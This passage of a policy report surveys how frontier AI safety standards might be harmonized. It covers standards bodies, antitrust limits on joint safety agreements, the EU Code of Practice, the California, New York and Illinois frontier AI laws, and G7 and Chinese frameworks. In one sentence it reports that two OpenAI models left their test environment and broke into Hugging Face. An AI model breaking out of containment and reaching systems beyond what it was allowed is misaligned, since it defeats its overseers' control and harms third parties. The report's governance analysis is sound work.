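Europe's main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work in a similar way, but their standards can have legal effect. If the European Commission requests a standard and accepts the result, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. In May 2023 the Commission asked for a set of AI standards by April 2025, and their committee missed the deadline.

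The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that mostly publishes voluntary guidance. Congress ordered NIST to develop its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2021, and NIST published it two years later. NIST also prepares drafts for formal standards bodies to take up. One covers how to test and evaluate AI, and the Frontier Model Forum commented on its outline in September 2025.

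Governance researchers have argued for this route since before the first safety frameworks existed. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon proposed that AI developers turn their own good practices into international standards. Such standards can spread across borders, partly because world trade rules pressure governments to base technical regulations on them. Outside auditors can also check compliance with a shared standard much more easily than with a framework that each company writes for itself and can change alone. Companies outside the leading group, and countries without a leading company, would also get a vote.

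Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026 alone, so a three-year standards process could produce thresholds for models that no one uses any longer. It makes sense to divide the work by how quickly each part changes. A formal body could standardize audits, incident reports and lines of responsibility now, because they change slowly and SaferAI's ratings suggest that the best existing governance provisions are already fairly good. Thresholds and tests need an author who can revise them within months.

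Companies are also trying to connect the two kinds of work. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia is meant to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply. This could make general standards more useful, but someone would still have to decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

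### What governments are offering

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, which gives it more direct experience than most public bodies have. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 12, 2026), it said that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it does not want to impose requirements.

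The institute could not impose them anyway. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. If the institute wrote the standard, it could be independent in its judgments and still hesitate to upset the companies, which could withdraw access.

Governments have also begun to agree on how to evaluate models. A network of public institutes that evaluate AI has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. It completed its first guidance on best practice for these evaluations in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluation methods are the part of a common standard that governments can most easily write without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

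The US government was negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). A government could go further and publish an official hazard scale with one definition for each level of danger, which would end the confusion between companies' risk labels. The agency in charge would need access to unreleased models, or each company would continue to rate its own.

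### How antitrust law treats rivals who agree on safety

Any standard that the companies write together is an agreement between competitors. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal regardless of any benefits.

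Safety benefits do not easily count under this scheme, which considers only benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Companies would therefore do better to argue that a safety standard helps the market work, for instance by giving customers reliable information about the models they buy.

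**Agreeing on a common test** is the safest of the cases. Courts normally apply the rule of reason to standard-setting, and a shared test leaves each company free to decide what to build and when to sell it. The risk comes from how the group runs the process.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a company that made boiler safety devices was also vice-chair of a committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange an official interpretation that his company's sales staff used to suggest that a rival's device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. If an employee of one AI company sat on the Authority's testing panel and skewed a ruling against a competitor, the Authority could face the same kind of claim.

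*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose when makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring tried to keep plastic pipe out of an influential electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its meeting, where members rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled that following the association's voting rules did not make the steel makers immune from antitrust liability. It accepted private safety standards if they are based on objective expert judgment and set through a procedure that keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

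The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge their standard-setting by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government of its work pays only actual damages if it loses a case, instead of triple. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. If three companies controlled their own Authority, it might fail the balance requirement. The Act protects only the organization, so participating companies would still face triple damages.

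An agreement to delay the release of better products is much riskier, because it limits what the companies compete on. In a close precedent, the US government sued the major carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled by agreeing to stop. The AI companies would instead be trying to reduce harm, but after the engineers' case a good motive may not protect them from liability.

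Four consumers brought such a claim on September 18, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They say the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their case rests almost entirely on public statements and that they do not allege the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew the risk and Altman's as proof of intent.

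A company can still delay its own model, as Anthropic did in November, because the Sherman Act's ban on agreements does not cover a decision made alone. It is less clear whether companies could agree that none of them will release a model until it passes a common test. The rule would delay only models that failed, and a company could shorten the delay by improving its safeguards. Courts would probably view it more favorably than a fixed pause for everyone. This kind of rule would also do the most for safety, so the companies have a strong reason to get legal advice on it first.

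**Shutting out companies that do not join.** The Authority could lawfully refuse to certify a model that failed an objective test open to everyone. It would face more legal risk if it kept competitors from applying, or if its members agreed not to supply or buy from uncertified companies. Courts can treat a joint boycott as illegal in itself when the group has market power or controls something rivals need in order to compete. A safety certificate could become something rivals need if large customers or insurers required it. Letting Cohere and others help write the rules would weaken both Gomez's criticism and a possible lawsuit.

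EU law leads to similar answers through different rules. It bans agreements that restrict competition, but under the European Commission's guidelines a standard normally falls outside the ban if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, companies are free not to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. The third condition is a problem for safety because a standard that companies may ignore does little to restrain them. They could make it binding, but they would then have to show that the benefits outweighed any harm and that the restriction was necessary.

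A European case also shows the difference between agreeing on a technical standard and agreeing to limit competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not object to some of the carmakers' other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By the same reasoning, AI companies could agree on a minimum level of safety, but a promise that none of them would exceed it would be legally risky.

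### Whether the companies need an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), who come from the other side of politics, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

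Specialists mostly think that a common standard does not need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Most of the experts surveyed in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to industries' long history of presenting anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete.

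Many of them did want guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. This process would suit a common test, because the companies could submit the actual procedure before they used it. Such a letter does not stop customers or competitors from suing.

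## Are laws and international agreements already creating a common framework?

Governments have begun to set common topics for safety frameworks, but they mostly leave each company to decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be. The EU has a detailed code for developers of the most capable models, three US states have passed very similar laws, and the G7 countries have a common reporting form.

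### How the EU Code works

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are harms large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act says little about how to do this. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which is part of the EU Code of Practice, supplies a method:

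1. The company identifies the risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it must look for others that its model might create.
2. It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be.
3. It sets risk tiers for each danger. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
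4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the risk again, or hold back the model.
5. It keeps safeguards in place for as long as the model is in use. They might include filtering the training data or giving users access in stages, and the company must also protect the model from theft.
6. It reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office receives the company's framework and a report on each model. It also receives reports of serious incidents, within two to 15 days depending on the harm.

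A company must send the AI Office its model report before putting the model on the market and must review its framework at least every 12 months, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP. The public may see much less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only when publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risk.

Measure 4.1 is the closest the Code comes to a common threshold. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk they will accept but must do so in advance, so they can't relax the limit just before a release. Suppose two companies measure how much their models help novices with a laboratory task that stands in for making a weapon. Company A accepts a rise of up to 10 percentage points in the novices' success rate, and Company B accepts up to 30. If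 each company's model raises the rate by 20 points, only Company A needs stronger safeguards before release. Both companies have measurable tiers, so both could comply with the Code unless the AI Office rejected Company B's reasons for its limit.

### Who signed the Code and what signing changes

When the Code opened for signature in mid-2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers signed. Mistral had published no framework after signing the Seoul commitments, but under the Code it must give the AI Office one for any model classified as posing systemic risk.

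Companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but they have to show in some other way that their methods are adequate. Signatories can use the Code to show this, and the Commission takes their commitments under it into account when it sets a fine. Signing still gives less protection than following a formal European standard would, because only the standard creates a legal presumption that the company complies.

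The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

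The regulators started from a weak position. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026).

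### Whether the Code is a common framework in practice

The Code has brought companies' procedures closer together. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly with the Code in mind, and in July 2026 it explained how its safety work fits the Code, as Daws (2026) describes in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. METR (2025) has published a safety framework template that draws mainly on the Code, so a company without a framework could start from the EU's structure.

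Governance is becoming more uniform too, as the Code requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing independent assurance that this management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for assigning the four roles.

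The Code could also make companies' safeguards more similar. Signatories accept that adequate measures will often have to be at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If one company develops a much better filter against weapons requests, the AI Office could ask why the others don't use something as good. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match better safeguards in some circumstances, but the Code would let a regulator press every signatory to do so. This depends on the AI Office having the expertise to recognize the state of the art and the confidence to insist on it.

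The AI Office can also compare the signatories' tiers, including details the companies don't publish. If it challenged the most permissive tiers, common limits could develop without changes to the Code. For now, companies can follow the Code's common procedure for setting thresholds and arrive at very different ones.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Developers that meet the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold have fewer duties, such as publishing basic information about each model and reporting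 serious incidents.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how the company approaches ten topics:

- using national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards
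- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting model weights
- responding to serious incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models

The statute's reference to industry-consensus best practices could give industry documents limited legal weight. A company has to describe how it approaches incorporating such practices, but the statute doesn't define them or require any particular one. A company could probably comply by explaining why it had adopted few of them. But if its framework promises to follow a Frontier Model Forum report, breaking that promise violates state law. Standards from the proposed Standards Authority could gain legal force in the same way, but only for companies whose frameworks promise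 to follow them.

The statute also partly settles the companies' disagreement over baselines. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general model these companies build. A company therefore can't use this exception just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. This gives companies a legal reason to measure their models against a world without foundation models, although the definition doesn't set a common capability threshold.

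California's penalties are small. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the act, gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million.

### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

SB 53 lets the state punish a company for breaking its own framework, so every ambitious promise in it creates a legal risk. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, including where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

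The arrangement has an advantage for safety because Anthropic can make experimental promises in its voluntary policy and change them several times a year without turning each one into a legal duty. But the voluntary policy may then be stricter than the document the state can enforce. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because it also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

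A legal minimum of this kind can coexist with higher voluntary standards, but it does little to raise them. It can even discourage companies from making strong promises in the legal document, since a company that promises less is less likely to break its promises. To avoid this, the state would have to set some of the document's content itself.

### How New York and Illinois changed the model

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill before California acted. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The governor then negotiated changes, which she signed in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education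 (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses almost the same definitions and ten topics as California's law and no longer forbids the release of unreasonably risky models. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties, originally $10 million for a first violation, by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York gave up its strongest provision when it aligned its law with California's. But it added the words "in detail" to the duty to describe each topic and gave a new state office the power to make rules, including extra reporting requirements.

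Illinois started from the same text and made it stricter. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, can see unredacted documents, and reports on the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law.

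| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

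The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have created a national compliance standard in practice, because companies offer the same models throughout the country. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. OpenAI supports this route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

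Laws and international agreements are creating a common standard for the topics companies address and what they report, but not a common level of safety. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the Illinois audits will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with weak thresholds could therefore pass its audit, while one with strict thresholds could fail for missing a test that its competitor never promised to run.

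### How detailed the frameworks should be

California still has to decide how much detail it will expect from companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The report describes a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives companies' incident reports.

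This approach needs fairly detailed frameworks, because nobody can verify a promise to "take appropriate measures". A useful framework would name the test, the result that triggers action, and the person who decides what to do. Detail also makes companies easier to compare, even when their thresholds differ. But under SB 53 each extra detail is another promise the state could enforce, so companies have a reason to stay vague unless regulators ask for more. New York's wording, "in detail", gives its regulators firmer grounds to ask for more than California's wording does.

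The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would require the state's AI office to write minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. The office would have to consider industry best practices, international standards and other states' rules. If the bill passed, New York could require common thresholds or safeguards, and the annual review would reduce the risk of the law requiring outdated methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have similar powers.

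### Whether Congress could override the states

Federal law could displace all three state acts, and SB 53 provides that it will not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

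Overriding state laws would by itself add little harmonization, because they are already so similar. A federal law with minimum thresholds would harmonize more than the states have, but one that only suspended state rules could leave American companies with no domestic duty to publish a framework. Illinois has tried to guard against a weaker substitute by letting companies follow a designated federal rule instead of its act only if that rule has equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. This condition would not protect the act from an outright federal ban.

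### What the G7 reporting form adds

Outside the EU and the US, the main shared instrument is a questionnaire. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through what they call the Hiroshima process. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Companies answer questions on seven subjects:

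- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting publicly on their systems
- governing the organization and handling incidents
- labeling AI-generated content
- investing in safety research
- advancing human and global interests

The OECD published the first answers in April 2025 and later analyzed reports from 20 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. None of the best-known Chinese developers took part. Many of the participants have no model that comes near a catastrophic threshold, which limits the questions the form can include.

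Shared reporting makes it easier to find out what companies do, and a missing or evasive answer may embarrass them. But the OECD doesn't verify the answers, and reporting doesn't require companies to change their decisions. Two companies can both complete the form even if one reports that it would stop at a low level of danger and the other reports that it has set no level. With a shared threshold, the same test result would mean the same thing at both companies, and outsiders could tell when one of them ignored it.

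### Chinese commitments and thresholds

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about safety, and support research on frontier risks. These topics overlap a good deal with those in the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that the Chinese companies did not promise to publish thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop if they could not stay below them.

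Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI did make that promise in Seoul, but none of them had published a framework by December 2025.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, published it in July 2025 as a template for developers. It uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning signs. A model below the yellow line can go into normal use with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and the developer should suspend development or deployment of a model above the red line.

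Much like the EU Code, the Shanghai framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Its red lines serve the same purpose as Western capability thresholds, but the framework also considers where a model will operate and who might misuse it. A model could therefore be acceptable in a controlled laboratory but not as a free download. This matters in China, where leading developers often release their models' weights.

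Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested models from several Chinese and American companies against one set of red and yellow lines. It found that none had crossed a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Those models are now old, and the companies had not agreed to be bound by the results. But the exercise showed that one institution can test competitors' models from different countries against the same thresholds.

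### How far each instrument goes

| Instrument | Common topics or reporting | Common thresholds | Common safeguards | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | A common method, but each company sets the levels | Partly, through the duty to consider the state of the art | A voluntary way to meet a binding law |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes | A common definition of catastrophe, but no capability levels | No | Binding, with each company held to its own framework |
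| G7 and OECD reporting | Yes | No | No | None |
| Chinese commitments of 2024 | Topics only | No | No | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Yes | Proposed | Proposed, in general terms | None |

The EU Code harmonizes the most among the instruments with legal backing, because it includes both common topics and a method for setting thresholds. The state laws and the OECD form cover only common topics and reporting, and the 2024 Chinese commitments cover only common topics. The Shanghai framework is the only one that proposes shared thresholds, and it is voluntary.
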